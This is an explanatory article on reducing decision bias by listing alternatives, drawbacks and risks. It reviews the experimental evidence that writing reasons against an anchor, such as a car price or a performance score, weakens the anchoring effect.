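# Listing alternatives, drawbacks and risks to reduce bias in decisions

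## What the three prompts are and which biases they target

Listing alternatives, drawbacks and risks is a procedure for making decisions. Before deciding, a person names more than one option, then at least one drawback of each option, then at least one risk of each option and roughly how likely it is. This is a form of debiasing, the psychologists' term for any procedure intended to reduce a systematic error in judgement. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese, 2025) describes a workshop for software designers that combined the three prompts, but nothing in the prompts is specific to software.

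For example, a commuter's car breaks down, and a colleague offers to sell her his. Her first thought is to say yes. Following the procedure, she writes down two alternatives, repairing her old car or taking the train. Then she writes down the drawbacks. The colleague's car would use up most of her savings, the repair would leave her without a car for two weeks, and the train would add half an hour to each journey. Finally, she writes down the risks. The colleague's car is old, so it is fairly likely to develop an expensive fault within a year. The garage may well find a second problem with her own car. The train line could close for engineering works, but that has happened only once since she moved there. She may still buy the colleague's car. The procedure only changes what she has in front of her when she decides, and it has no rule for weighing the entries against each other.

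The case for such a procedure is that people leave out a lot when they make decisions. *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) describes an experiment in which business students listed everything that mattered to them in choosing a summer internship, then ticked the objectives they considered relevant on a master list written by other people. The average student ticked 15 but had thought of only about half of them unaided. In a follow-up study, about half the participants explained such gaps by saying that they had concentrated on one category of objectives, which crowded out the others. Soll and colleagues call this narrow thinking and see some version of it behind many biases. Each of the three prompts is an instruction to keep looking after the first answer comes to mind.

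### The biases and how researchers demonstrated them

Soll and colleagues define a bias as a deviation from an objective standard such as logic, probability theory or the facts. An unusual taste is therefore not a bias. Someone who keeps planning to eat well but giving in to snacks needs debiasing, while someone who eats badly as planned does not.

Anchoring bias is the tendency to keep judgements too close to an anchor, which is a number or idea that a person meets early and compares later judgements with. In the classic demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in groups that saw the wheel stop at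 10 and 45 in groups that saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished thinking. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

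Later researchers have mostly confirmed the effect. The Many Labs 1 project, in which many laboratories reran well-known experiments, replicated a related anchoring study, according to *Ok Google*. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, call anchoring very robust but say psychologists have not yet agreed on what causes it. The effect can be small when the number is plainly arbitrary. *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan* describes a study in which people considered digits of their own phone numbers before answering the question about African countries. The digits accounted for only about 2% of the variation in students' estimates, and the study found no reliable link among paid online workers. Some of the workers had probably looked up the answer, since about 9% of them gave exactly a figure available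 online.

In everyday decisions the anchor is more often an idea than a number. Borowa and colleagues give the example of a software architect (the person who decides on the main parts of a system and how they connect) who settles on the first solution that comes to mind and keeps it even when it needs to change. For the commuter, the colleague's offer is an anchor in both senses, since his car is the first option she considers and his price is the first price. But it is an assumption that the two are one bias. Experimenters can measure how far a number shifts an estimate, but they have no similar scale for attachment to a first idea. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, point out that researchers now regard "anchoring" as a label for several separable effects, so a remedy for numerical anchors might not work for ideas.

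Confirmation bias is seeking, or giving more weight to, evidence that fits what one already believes. The best-known demonstration is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule, and invited them to discover it by proposing other sets of three, each of which he marked as fitting or not. Most participants quickly guessed a rule, such as "even numbers going up by two", and tested it with sets that obeyed it, such as 8, 10, 12. These sets all fitted, and most of these participants then announced a wrong rule. Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so only a set that broke their own guess, such as 1, 2, 3, could have revealed the mistake. In real choices, people also interpret ambiguous information in favour of the option they are already leaning towards, according to research cited by Soll and colleagues.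 The commuter may take the low mileage of her colleague's car as a sign of gentle use, when it could equally mean that the car has stood rusting.

Optimism bias is rating good outcomes as more likely, or bad ones as less likely, than they are. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein had college students compare their chances of various life events with their classmates'. On average the students rated their chances of good events as higher and of bad events as lower, which cannot be true of a whole group. Any one student might have been right, so the error can be seen only in the group's average.

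Tversky and Kahneman describe another way the same bias can arise, from the structure of plans. In an experiment they report, most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time, than bet on a single draw from a bag that was half red. The single draw was the better bet, because the chance of drawing red seven times in a row is 0.9^7, or about 0.48. They attribute this to people starting from the 90% chance of one draw and adjusting too little. A plan with many steps looks safer than it is for the same reason, since every step has to go well. On this account, some optimism results from anchoring, so the biases are not entirely separate.

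Optimism bias is easy to confuse with two related ideas. One is overconfidence, which means being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. In typical experiments of the 1970s, people were right only about 75% of the time when they gave their answer a 90% chance of being correct, and wrong about a fifth of the time when they said they were certain. Overconfident people can also be pessimists, like a farmer who is certain, on thin evidence, that frost will ruin the harvest. *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, describes overconfidence as rampant in fields from surgery to strategy, and names weather forecasters and bridge players among the rare people who largely avoid it.

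The planning fallacy means underestimating the time or cost of one's own task even when similar tasks ran over. The commuter commits it if she decides to repair the car herself in one Saturday, although her last two repairs each took a whole weekend. It is narrower than general optimism because the person has contrary evidence from their own work. According to Aczel and colleagues, people are better at avoiding it when they estimate how long someone else will take.

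### Drawbacks and risks

A drawback is a disadvantage that an option is certain to have. A risk is a harmful event that may or may not happen. Borowa and colleagues count a software component's expensive licence as a drawback, because whoever picks the component pays for the licence. One risk in their study is that a server may stop responding if it receives too many requests.

The distinction matters because drawbacks and risks should be weighed differently. A drawback counts in full, and the only question is whether the option is still worth it. A risk should count in proportion to its probability, which a person can sometimes lower, for instance by having a mechanic inspect the colleague's car before the sale. People also find out about them differently. They can look up the price of a licence, but they have to estimate the chance of an engine failure, usually from what happened to similar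 engines.

People can blur the line between drawbacks and risks by how they phrase things. "It might turn out expensive" sounds like a risk, but if the price is already known, it is a drawback that the speaker has softened. The distinction also depends on the time frame. Over a year of commuting by train, some delays are practically certain, so delay in general is a drawback of the train, while a delay on the morning of a particular job interview is a risk. People who keep separate lists have to decide which they mean. Separate lists also help keep them from detailing every certain drawback while staying too optimistic about everything uncertain.

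### Which prompt targets which bias

Borowa and colleagues aim the options prompt at both anchoring and confirmation bias because both narrow the range of solutions a person considers. Anchoring fixes attention on one idea, and confirmation bias then makes the person unlikely to give that idea up when evidence goes against it. The person therefore has to write down the alternatives before coming to believe that one of them is best.

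The link to confirmation bias is the weaker half of this argument. People can name two other options without looking for evidence against their favourite, and those with a strong favourite can name two that nobody would pick. Soll and colleagues note that once people are fixated on one type of solution, their further ideas are often variants of it. An earlier version of the method, described in *Debiasing architectural decision-making* (Borowa, Jarek and colleagues, 2022), had a separate remedy for confirmation bias. One member of each team listened for remarks that dismissed new ideas without a reason, such as "We already decided that". Teams rarely used this remedy, so the options prompt replaced it in the 2025 version. Nobody in that line of work has tested the options prompt by itself, so its pairing with confirmation bias rests on an argument.

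The drawback prompt targets anchoring. Borowa, Dwornik and Zalewski (2021), in *Is knowledge the key?*, recorded student teams designing software and found that anchoring lay behind most of the biased arguments for a solution, and that the students seldom argued against one. They therefore proposed that whoever presents a solution should also present at least one drawback of it. Research on numerical anchors suggests a possible mechanism. According to the theory of selective accessibility, anchors guide search and retrieval towards what Soll and colleagues call "anchor-consistent information". A person who has to name a fault must instead search memory for facts that count against the solution. If the prompt works this way, it should also help against confirmation bias, perhaps more than the options prompt does, and matching each prompt to one bias is partly a matter of convenience.

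The risk prompt targets optimism bias. Borowa and colleagues reason that people tend to make over-optimistic predictions, so they should explicitly discuss what could go wrong. Tversky and Kahneman explain more of the mechanism. People judge how dangerous an undertaking is by the dangers they can call to mind, so they may grossly underestimate the risk when some dangers are hard to conceive of or do not occur to them. Writing risks down brings more dangers to mind. But the same mechanism can produce the opposite error, because vividly describing many difficulties can make an expedition look exceedingly dangerous, even though the ease of imagining a disaster need not reflect how likely it is. Each risk therefore needs a probability beside it, since a list of risks alone may replace one bias with another.

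None of the three prompts specifically targets overconfidence or the planning fallacy. The risk prompt may reduce both, since listing three ways a repair could overrun gives a person some reason to be less sure of the finishing date. But the commuter could list those risks and still estimate that the repair will take one Saturday.

### Where the prompts belong among debiasing methods

The classic account of debiasing is Baruch Fischhoff's 1982 chapter *Debiasing*. Fischhoff compares debiasing to destructive testing, in which engineers push a design until it fails to learn where they can trust it. If a debiasing attempt eliminates the bias, judgement improves. He distinguished four kinds of treatment, which later writers treat as levels of increasing effort. *Debiasing Through Observational Learning* lists them as a warning that a bias may occur, a description of the direction in which it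 distorts judgement, feedback on the person's own judgements, and training with extensive coaching. The commuter would get a warning if a friend told her that first offers sway people. She would get a description if the friend added that she will probably agree to a price too near the one her colleague names. Feedback would mean going through what she paid for her last few cars and what they were worth. Training would mean practising on many purchases with a coach.

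The levels that take little effort have a poor record. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a public record of replications, reports a 2021 replication attempt that found evidence against the claim that warning people beforehand changes how far they adjust from an anchor they produced themselves. Borowa, Dwornik and Zalewski found that a simple presentation about biases did not help their students. Aczel and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that people need to know about a bias, have specific strategies for coping with it, and recognise when to use them.

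The three prompts are strategies of that sort, so they do not fit neatly into any one of Fischhoff's levels. The levels describe how much teaching a person receives, and the same prompts could be taught with a line on a form or through months of coaching. Borowa and colleagues class their workshop at the third level because the participants received personal feedback while they practised.

Soll and colleagues make a different distinction, between modifying the person and modifying the environment. Their example is saving for retirement, where many people wrongly believe that investments grow in a straight line. Teaching them about compound interest changes how they think. Showing them a graph of their future wealth under different contributions changes how the choice appears. A plan can also work with a bias, for example by raising contributions only out of future pay rises, so that nobody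 feels a loss. Teaching someone to use the three prompts unaided modifies the person. A company that won't approve a purchase until someone has filled in boxes for alternatives, drawbacks and risks has changed the environment to prompt better thinking. The employee no longer has to remember the method or notice the risk of bias, but may still fill in the boxes carelessly.

Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, sort the methods slightly differently, into those that change a person's ability or motivation, those that change the thinking strategy, and those that change how a choice is structured. The method in their review most similar to the prompts is consider-the-opposite, a thinking strategy that asks people to give reasons why their first judgement may be wrong. Motivation seems the least promising target. Paying for accuracy did not reduce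 the bias of the people watching the wheel of fortune, and Aczel and colleagues report a large review that found little evidence that people behave more rationally when stakes are high. More motivation may just make people try harder with the wrong method.

### What a study can measure

Whether the prompts work depends on whether researchers measure visible bias, the accuracy of judgements, or the quality of outcomes.

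Bias is easiest to count when it is visible. Borowa and colleagues had their participants think aloud, then read the transcripts and marked statements as biased or not. They counted it as anchoring if someone said Django, a toolkit for building websites, would be the best choice and the context didn't show why the speaker preferred it or whether they had considered alternatives. This definition is reasonable, but people who have just learned to mention alternatives will make fewer such remarks, even if the alternatives played no part in their choice. Borowa and colleagues did not score the designs, so their counts are evidence about how people argued.

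Researchers need a right answer to measure accuracy. The multiplication problem shows that removing a bias need not make a judgement accurate. The anchoring effect there is the gap between the students who answered 2,250 and those who answered 512. If training led both groups to answer 1,000, the gap would vanish, but both answers would still be about forty times too low. Removing a bias can even make a judgement worse if the bias had been offsetting another error. According to Borowa and colleagues, Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen deliberately anchored software developers on pessimistic estimates in 2018 to offset the developers' over-optimistic forecasts of how long their work would take, reportedly with success. Removing only the anchoring effect would have made those forecasts over-optimistic again.

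Some studies measure whether people choose an option known to be inferior. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge gave 290 graduate students a single training session against confirmation bias and had them solve a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The course timetable determined whether students solved the case before or after the session, and they did not know the two were connected. Trained students were 19% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis. This is stronger evidence than a count of biased remarks, but the study tested a different training from the three prompts, and the students' answers had no real consequences.

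Outcomes are the hardest to measure, because they depend on luck and on how well people carry out what they decided. The commuter may sensibly turn down the old car, which then runs for ten more years. Aczel and colleagues note that people tend to judge decisions by their results, which is misleading when the world is uncertain. The Behavioural Insights Team warn that good calibration (a match between how sure people are and how often they are right) does not guarantee a good decision every time. Only an average over many decisions could reveal an improvement, and few researchers can follow that many. In his chapter, Fischhoff observed that people's judgement seems good enough to get most of them through life, and wondered whether better judgement would have made them richer or healthier.

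Two statistics recur in this research. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation (the typical distance of individual scores from the average), so a d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Borowa and colleagues describe this threshold as a less than 5% chance that their hypothesis is false, which is a common misreading. Researchers calculate p by assuming there is no effect, so p is not the probability that this assumption is true. A small p also doesn't mean the effect is large, because even a trivial d will be significant with enough participants, while a sizeable d can miss significance with only a few dozen.

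## Giving reasons why a number is wrong, to weaken an anchor

Consider-the-opposite is easy to apply to a number. Someone who sees a figure, such as an asking price, writes down one or more reasons why it is wrong before making their own estimate. The technique is also easy to test, because if it works, it should narrow the gap between the estimates of people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one. Psychologists still dispute how anchors affect people's thinking, and therefore why the technique would work.

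### How a number pulls an estimate towards it

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment, which Tversky and Kahneman used to explain the unfinished multiplications. People start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. Suppose the commuter would have valued her colleague's car at £3,000 if he had not named a price, but he asks for £4,000. She considers £3,800, then £3,600, and stops there because £3,600 no longer seems unreasonable. On this account, a written objection to the asking price gives her a reason to keep lowering her estimate.

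But anchors also affect people who have not yet made an estimate to adjust. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, describe an experiment by Jacowitz and Kahneman, who first asked people to estimate quantities such as the height of Mount Everest without giving them an anchor. For each quantity, they chose a low number that 15% of the estimates fell below and a high number that 15% fell above. They then asked a new group whether the true value was higher or lower than one of these numbers. If the numbers had no influence, about 15% of the new group should have placed the value below the low number, and about 15% above the high one. Far more did in both cases. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, also report no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor.

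The main rival explanation is selective accessibility, which the psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack developed in the 1990s. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) illustrates it with the question of whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. People first test whether the price could be 40,000 marks by searching memory for facts that would fit, for instance that a Mercedes or a BMW costs even more. When they then make their own estimate, they rely on what comes to mind most easily, which is now mostly expensive cars, even if they have rejected 40,000 marks as too high.

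Several experiments support the idea that people recall facts that agree with the anchor. In one that Chapman and Johnson describe, people judged whether Germany's average temperature was above or below either 5°C or 20°C. Those who had considered 5°C were then quicker to recognise words such as "cold" and "snow", and those who had considered 20°C were quicker with "hot" and "sun". In another, people compared the length of the river Elbe with a number, then listed what came to mind about the river. A high number brought up thoughts that implied a long river, and a low number brought up thoughts that implied a short one. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* cites a further finding that people take longer to estimate if they had to hurry the comparison, possibly because they still have to recall the facts.

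Some anchors seem to work without bringing relevant facts to mind. Strack and Mussweiler found that a number presented as the height of the Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of its height but not its width, which fits their theory that anchors work through such facts. But Timothy Wilson and his colleagues found that comparing a number with the count of doctors in a phone book shifted people's later estimates of how many countries belong to the United Nations, even though doctors should not bring facts about the United Nations to mind.

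If selective accessibility is right, a written objection takes effect between the comparison and the estimate. People still think of the Mercedes, but they also think of some small, cheap cars, so they base the estimate on a more mixed set of facts. The theory also predicts that writing down reasons in favour of the anchor should change little, because people have already thought of those reasons. Insufficient adjustment suggests instead that such reasons ought to make people stop adjusting even earlier.

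Two other explanations matter for the experiments below. One is that people take the number as a hint, since the experimenter presumably had some reason to mention it. A request for objections would then work as a hint in the other direction. The other is scale distortion, in which the anchor changes how people use the numbers but not their beliefs about the object. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (Wong and Limongi, 2024) illustrates this with judgements of animals' weights. After someone has judged the weight of a rabbit, a given number of kilograms feels different when they judge a giraffe. If this explanation is right, collecting facts against the anchor should have little effect.

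### Reasons for the anchor and reasons against it

Chapman and Johnson tested the prediction about agreeing and disagreeing reasons. In their first experiment, 24 students stated the highest rent they would pay for apartments described by distance from campus, appearance and safety. The anchor was either the best apartment in the set, which they had already priced at about $434 on average, or the worst, which they had priced at about $126. Before pricing each new apartment, some students picked the feature on which it was most like the anchor, some picked the feature on which it differed most, and a control group picked the feature in between.

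The control group offered more for an apartment when they saw it beside the best one than beside the worst. Students who looked for similarities showed a similar effect. Among students who looked for differences, the effect was about three quarters smaller than in the control group and could have been due to chance. With only 24 students, though, the overall test for a difference between the three instructions was not statistically significant.

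The computer hid each description in a box that students opened with the mouse, so Chapman and Johnson could record how long they looked at each one. Students in the control group spent longer on an apartment's best feature when the anchor apartment was attractive (1.61 seconds against 1.32), and longer on its worst feature when the anchor was unattractive. They concentrated on whatever resembled the anchor without being told to. Students looking for differences showed the reverse pattern, which is less informative because they were following an instruction. The data suggested that looking times accounted for the effect on rents, but the result was too weak to be reliable.

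This experiment is useful for the wider procedure because its anchor was a whole apartment with good and bad points, which is closer to a favourite option than a bare number is. Finding the biggest difference between two apartments also resembles naming a drawback. However, the experiment measured a price, and nobody had to give up an apartment they strongly wanted.

In the second experiment, run in the spring of 1993, 172 students judged whether the chance of the United States sending troops to the former Yugoslavia within a year was above or below either 30% or 70%, and then estimated it. Those who gave no reasons estimated 29.5% after the low anchor and 53.5% after the high one, a gap of 24 points. The gap was 17 points among students who first wrote one reason that agreed with their anchor, which is not reliably different from 24, and 6 points among those who wrote one reason against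 it. The drop from 24 to 6 was significant, but the difference between 17 and 6 was only marginal. The evidence that writing a reason against an anchor weakens it is therefore stronger than the evidence that this works better than writing a reason for it.

Chapman and Johnson understandably left out 13 students who were told to write a reason but wrote none, so the 6-point gap applies only to people who managed to follow the instruction. The instruction probably helps people least when they cannot think of an objection.

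Chapman and Johnson argue that the students were not simply taking hints from the request. If asking for a reason against 70% hinted that the true figure was lower, asking for a reason in favour should have hinted that it was at least that high, and so strengthened the anchor, but it did not. In a later experiment, they gave students less reason to see the anchor as a hint by using the last two digits of each student's own social security number. Students compared these digits, as a percentage, with the chance of a Republican winning the 1996 presidential election, and then estimated that chance. The correlation between digits and estimates was 0.45 among students who gave no reason and 0.36 among those who gave a reason that agreed with the anchor. It fell to 0.20, and was no longer significant, among those who gave a reason against it. Only 15% of the students thought the digits were informative,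 and the instruction had a similar effect whether or not they thought so. This experiment also lost participants, and the analysis covers 190 of 234 students.

Their final experiment shows that thinking more about a topic is not enough to weaken an anchor. Students listed five to ten things they did that were good for their health and five to ten that were bad for it, or made similar lists about their exposure to property crime. Later they estimated national deaths from heart disease and cancer, and the number of crime victims in Chicago, each after a high or a low anchor. Students who had made lists about health were more swayed by the anchor on the health question. The lists about crime had a similar but non-significant effect on the crime question. Chapman and Johnson suggest that the lists gave students more facts from which to pick those that fit the anchor. If so, the commuter needs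 reasons why her colleague's price is wrong, and thinking about the good and bad points of cars in general before he names it will not protect her.

### A dented Opel and a German election

Mussweiler and colleagues tested the method outside the laboratory. An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to garages and dealerships, told the staff that his girlfriend had dented it, and asked whether it was worth repairing. He mentioned that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, or for about 5,000. The 60 men he spoke to, 44 mechanics and 16 dealers, all had more than five years' experience, could inspect the car, and did not know they were in an experiment. He asked half of them only for their own valuation. Before asking the other half, he said that a friend had called the price too high (or too low) and asked them for reasons against the price.

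Experts who gave no arguments valued the car at 3,563 marks on average after hearing the high price and 2,520 after the low one, a gap of 1,043 marks. Experts who gave arguments averaged 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347 marks, which is two thirds smaller. The difference between the gaps was significant, but each of the four groups had only 15 experts, so the two-thirds figure is a rough estimate.

Hints are harder to rule out here than in the social security experiment, because the experimenter asked for arguments and also passed on a second opinion that contradicted the first. That opinion alone might have led an expert to change his valuation. Mussweiler and colleagues considered a version of this worry, that mechanics were too polite to contradict a customer's high price until the question made it acceptable. They point out that politeness cannot explain why the low price also had less influence,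 since a customer would hardly mind hearing that his car is worth more. They also found that experts who listed more arguments against the high price tended to value the car lower, but the correlation was weak, and there was no reliable one for the low price.

The experts found an average of 2.67 arguments against the high price but only 1.33 against the low one. Mussweiler and colleagues think the low price seemed reasonable to the experts, and the average valuation across all groups, 2,999 marks, was close to it. Arguing against an anchor probably works best when the anchor is unreasonable.

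In their second study, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students to estimate the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would become an opposition candidate. The students first compared each chance with 20% or 80%, numbers they believed to be random. Then one group listed three arguments why these things would happen, another listed three arguments why they would not, and a third listed none. The researchers converted the answers to standard deviations above or below the average answer to each question.

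Without arguments, the estimates were 0.37 after the high anchor and −0.39 after the low one, a gap of 0.76. Arguments moved the estimates up or down by a similar amount whichever anchor the student had seen, and the gap did not shrink reliably in either group. Looking only at students who argued against their own anchor, however, the gap reversed. Those who saw 80% and argued for a low chance averaged −0.26, and those who saw 20% and argued for a high chance averaged 0.12, so the arguments more than cancelled the anchor. Among students who argued in the same direction as their anchor, the averages were 0.89 and −0.67, and the gap doubled.

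These groups had only ten or eleven students each, so the exact figures are unreliable. The doubled gap also conflicts with Chapman and Johnson's finding that reasons agreeing with the anchor add nothing to its effect, possibly because three arguments bring up facts that one does not. But the pattern suggests that an objection pushes the estimate away from the anchor by an amount that depends on the arguments and may not match the error. Mussweiler and colleagues concede in a note that the method can distort an accurate judgement if the person is correcting for an influence that was never there.

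They see one large advantage over warnings, which is that someone listing objections only has to suspect that the number is wrong, while someone given only a warning must work out in which direction the anchor has distorted their judgement, and by how much. Röseler (2024) adds to the evidence against warnings with three replications, 657 participants in all, in which forewarning made no difference to anchoring. But in the experiments on listing objections, the experimenter told participants whether to argue that the number was too high or too low. Someone using the method alone has to decide that first.

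### Two reasons from 1,221 public employees

*Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest test of the method among these experiments, a survey of 1,221 public employees in the United Kingdom. The participants were recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. About 41% worked in education and 23% in health care, and nearly a third were managers. Each participant considered two invented situations taken from earlier Italian experiments. In one, they set the maximum number of days staff could take to answer a citizen's email. In the other, they rated an employee's performance from 0 to 100.

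Participants saw either a low or a high anchor, and half of them also had to give two reasons why the anchor was wrong before answering. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for two reasons because the six academics and public employees who tested the task found a third noticeably harder, and because earlier research suggested that asking for many reasons can backfire. Participants had to type an answer to continue, so this study largely avoids the problem of people skipping the reasons. Only 1.5% of the data were missing.

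| Task | Reasons given | Low anchor | High anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email | None | 3.69 | 23.73 | 20.04 |
| Days to answer an email | Two | 5.20 | 19.00 | 13.80 |
| Performance rating | None | 69.69 | 88.24 | 18.55 |
| Performance rating | Two | 71.73 | 81.56 | 9.83 |

Giving two reasons narrowed the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups by 6.24 days (31%) in the email task and 8.72 points (47%) in the rating task. Both groups' answers shifted significantly in both tasks. About three quarters of the narrowing in each task came from people who saw the high anchor, which fits the finding that car experts had more arguments against the high price. But in the email task, the high answers also had more room to move, because the low answers were already near zero. The low answers rose by only 1.5 days, but that was an increase of about 40%.

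Even with the reasons, the anchors still had a lot of influence, and the remaining gaps were each about 1.2 standard deviations. For the email task, the gap without reasons was 1.37 standard deviations. The reasons made that gap 31% smaller in days but shrank it much less in Cohen's d, because they also made people's answers less spread out.

Nagtegaal and colleagues also compared managers with other employees. After giving reasons, other employees who saw the high anchor in the email task changed their answers significantly, but managers did not. With the low performance rating, managers changed their answers significantly and other employees did not. The researchers advise caution because they had not planned this comparison and had few managers in each group. It is also hard to think of a mechanism that would produce this pattern.

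The design leaves two larger questions open. One is how much of the change comes from the reasons. Participants who saw the high anchor had to explain why it was too high, so they learned from the question that somebody thought it was. The experiment had no group that read "this number is too high" without giving reasons, so it can't show how much effect that information has on its own. Chapman and Johnson's finding about agreeing reasons suggests that such hints don't explain all of the change, but it comes from a few hundred students, and Mussweiler and colleagues' election study contradicts it.

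The experiment can't show whether the answers became more accurate, because nobody answered without an anchor. Without one, these employees might have given an average rating of 87 or 78, and the table is consistent with both. If the average would have been 87, the high anchor hardly misled anyone, and the two reasons took the ratings from about right to too low. If it would have been 78, the reasons helped with both the high and the low anchor.

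The answers to the email task can be roughly checked against British law, which gives most public bodies a maximum of 20 days to respond to a formal request for information. Giving reasons lowered the high-anchor group's average answer from just above that limit to just below it, while the low-anchor group's average stayed far below. The check is rough because the task involved an ordinary email rather than a formal request, and a legal maximum is not a correct answer. In the original Italian study, where the law allowed 30 days, the average answer was 31.82 days with the low anchor and 53.07 with the high one. Even the Italian low-anchor average exceeded the British high-anchor average, so differences between the countries or the surveys mattered at least as much as the anchors.

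### Judging a supplier by its old scores

Wong and Limongi ran a similar test with 406 people in Britain who averaged more than six years' experience evaluating suppliers. Participants read that a supplier had scored either 2 or 8 out of 9 on cost a year earlier, then rated its current cost, quality, service and delivery from a description that was the same for everyone. Some had to give two reasons why the old cost score was too low or too high.

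The old score affected all four ratings in the groups that received no help, even though participants had read that the four were independent. Among participants who saw the 8, those who gave two reasons rated cost at 5.75, compared with 6.21 for those who gave none. They also rated quality lower and said they were less likely to use the supplier again, but their service and delivery ratings did not differ significantly. Among participants who saw the 2, giving reasons had no significant effect on any of these measures.

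These results are weaker than they look. Wong and Limongi used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. None of the three improvements after the high score would have been significant with the more usual two-tailed test. Wong and Limongi also found no significant interaction for any of the four ratings, meaning no reliable evidence that the help participants received changed the size of the anchoring effect. The exception was the chance of using the supplier again, where the gap between high and low anchors was 13.4 percentage points without reasons and 2.3 points with them, because both groups moved a little towards each other.

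Wong and Limongi also tried a remedy based on scale distortion. Before seeing the old score, some participants imagined the best possible supplier, who would deserve a 9, and the worst possible one, who would deserve a 1. This raised all four ratings among people who then saw the low score and had no significant effect among those who saw the high one. They conclude that high and low anchors need different remedies. A simpler explanation is that imagining the two suppliers made everyone a little more generous, which would look like debiasing when the anchor is low. Average ratings also rose slightly in the high-score group.

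### The evidence across many studies

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies), covers 2,601 measured effects, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was large, with a Hedges' g (Cohen's d corrected for small samples) of 0.825, and it stayed large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. According to the abstract, the effect was smaller or absent in studies that used random anchors, payment for accuracy or a debiasing intervention, but the abstract gives no figure for debiasing. This evidence therefore doesn't show how much writing objections reduces the effect.

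About 94% of the variation in results around the average reflects real differences between the studies, and the rest is due to chance. That is unsurprising, since the research covers questions as different as the temperature of Antarctica and the likelihood of nuclear war, according to Mussweiler, Englich and Strack in *Anchoring effect*. It also makes it hard to compare studies. Those that tried to reduce anchoring probably also differed from the rest in their questions and participants, and any of these differences could explain a smaller effect.

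Varying the conditions within one experiment avoids this problem. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* did so with 1,968 participants and a preregistered plan. Debiasing also reduced anchoring in this experiment, which is better evidence than the comparison between studies. Paying people for accuracy made little or no difference, although the meta-analysis had linked incentives to smaller effects. More extreme anchors and a distracting second task made anchoring stronger.

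The metastudy's results fitted selective accessibility, the theory behind the method, less well than they fitted insufficient adjustment or an account based on noise in people's judgements. Writing down objections could still work if selective accessibility is wrong, since an objection can also give someone a reason to keep adjusting. The method's success is therefore little help in deciding which theory is right. *A Guide to the Literature on Anchoring* holds that several mental processes produce the same outcome. If so, an objection may counter only some of them, which would explain why an effect remained in nearly every experiment above.

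Two studies tested related instructions on language models, though neither asked the models to argue against the number. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found that telling models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions tested, while letting them reason for longer did not. With so few questions, the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) asked models for several weighted estimates instead of one, and found that asking for weights increased errors on some probability problems.

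### When the anchor carries information

Calling an anchor's influence a bias assumes that the number is uninformative. This is true of a number from a wheel of fortune, which is why experimenters use one, but it is often false elsewhere. A seller's price, last year's rating and a supplier's old score are all evidence about the thing being judged, so they should get some weight.

How much they should count depends on how reliable they are. Suppose that the commuter's own guess of £3,000 is typically wrong by about £1,000. Her colleague has based his £4,000 on recent sales of similar cars, and prices set that way are typically wrong by about £500. If the two errors are unrelated and neither source leans high or low, the best estimate is a weighted average, and the weight on the colleague's price is

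1,000² / (1,000² + 500²) = 0.8.

The best estimate is therefore 0.8 × £4,000 + 0.2 × £3,000 = £3,800. An experimenter would see that she had moved four fifths of the way towards an anchor. If she wrote down objections and lowered her estimate to £3,400, she would appear less biased but would on average be further from the truth. A random number in place of the price should get zero weight, so any movement towards it would be an error.

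In the Opel experiment, whether the arguments made the experts more accurate depends on which price they thought they were estimating. Before the experiment, an independent expert estimated that a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car and sell it for 4,500. The arguments lowered the average valuation from 3,563 to 3,130 marks after the high anchor and raised it from 2,520 to 2,783 after the low one. Both changes brought the average closer to 3,300, but the first moved it further from 4,500.

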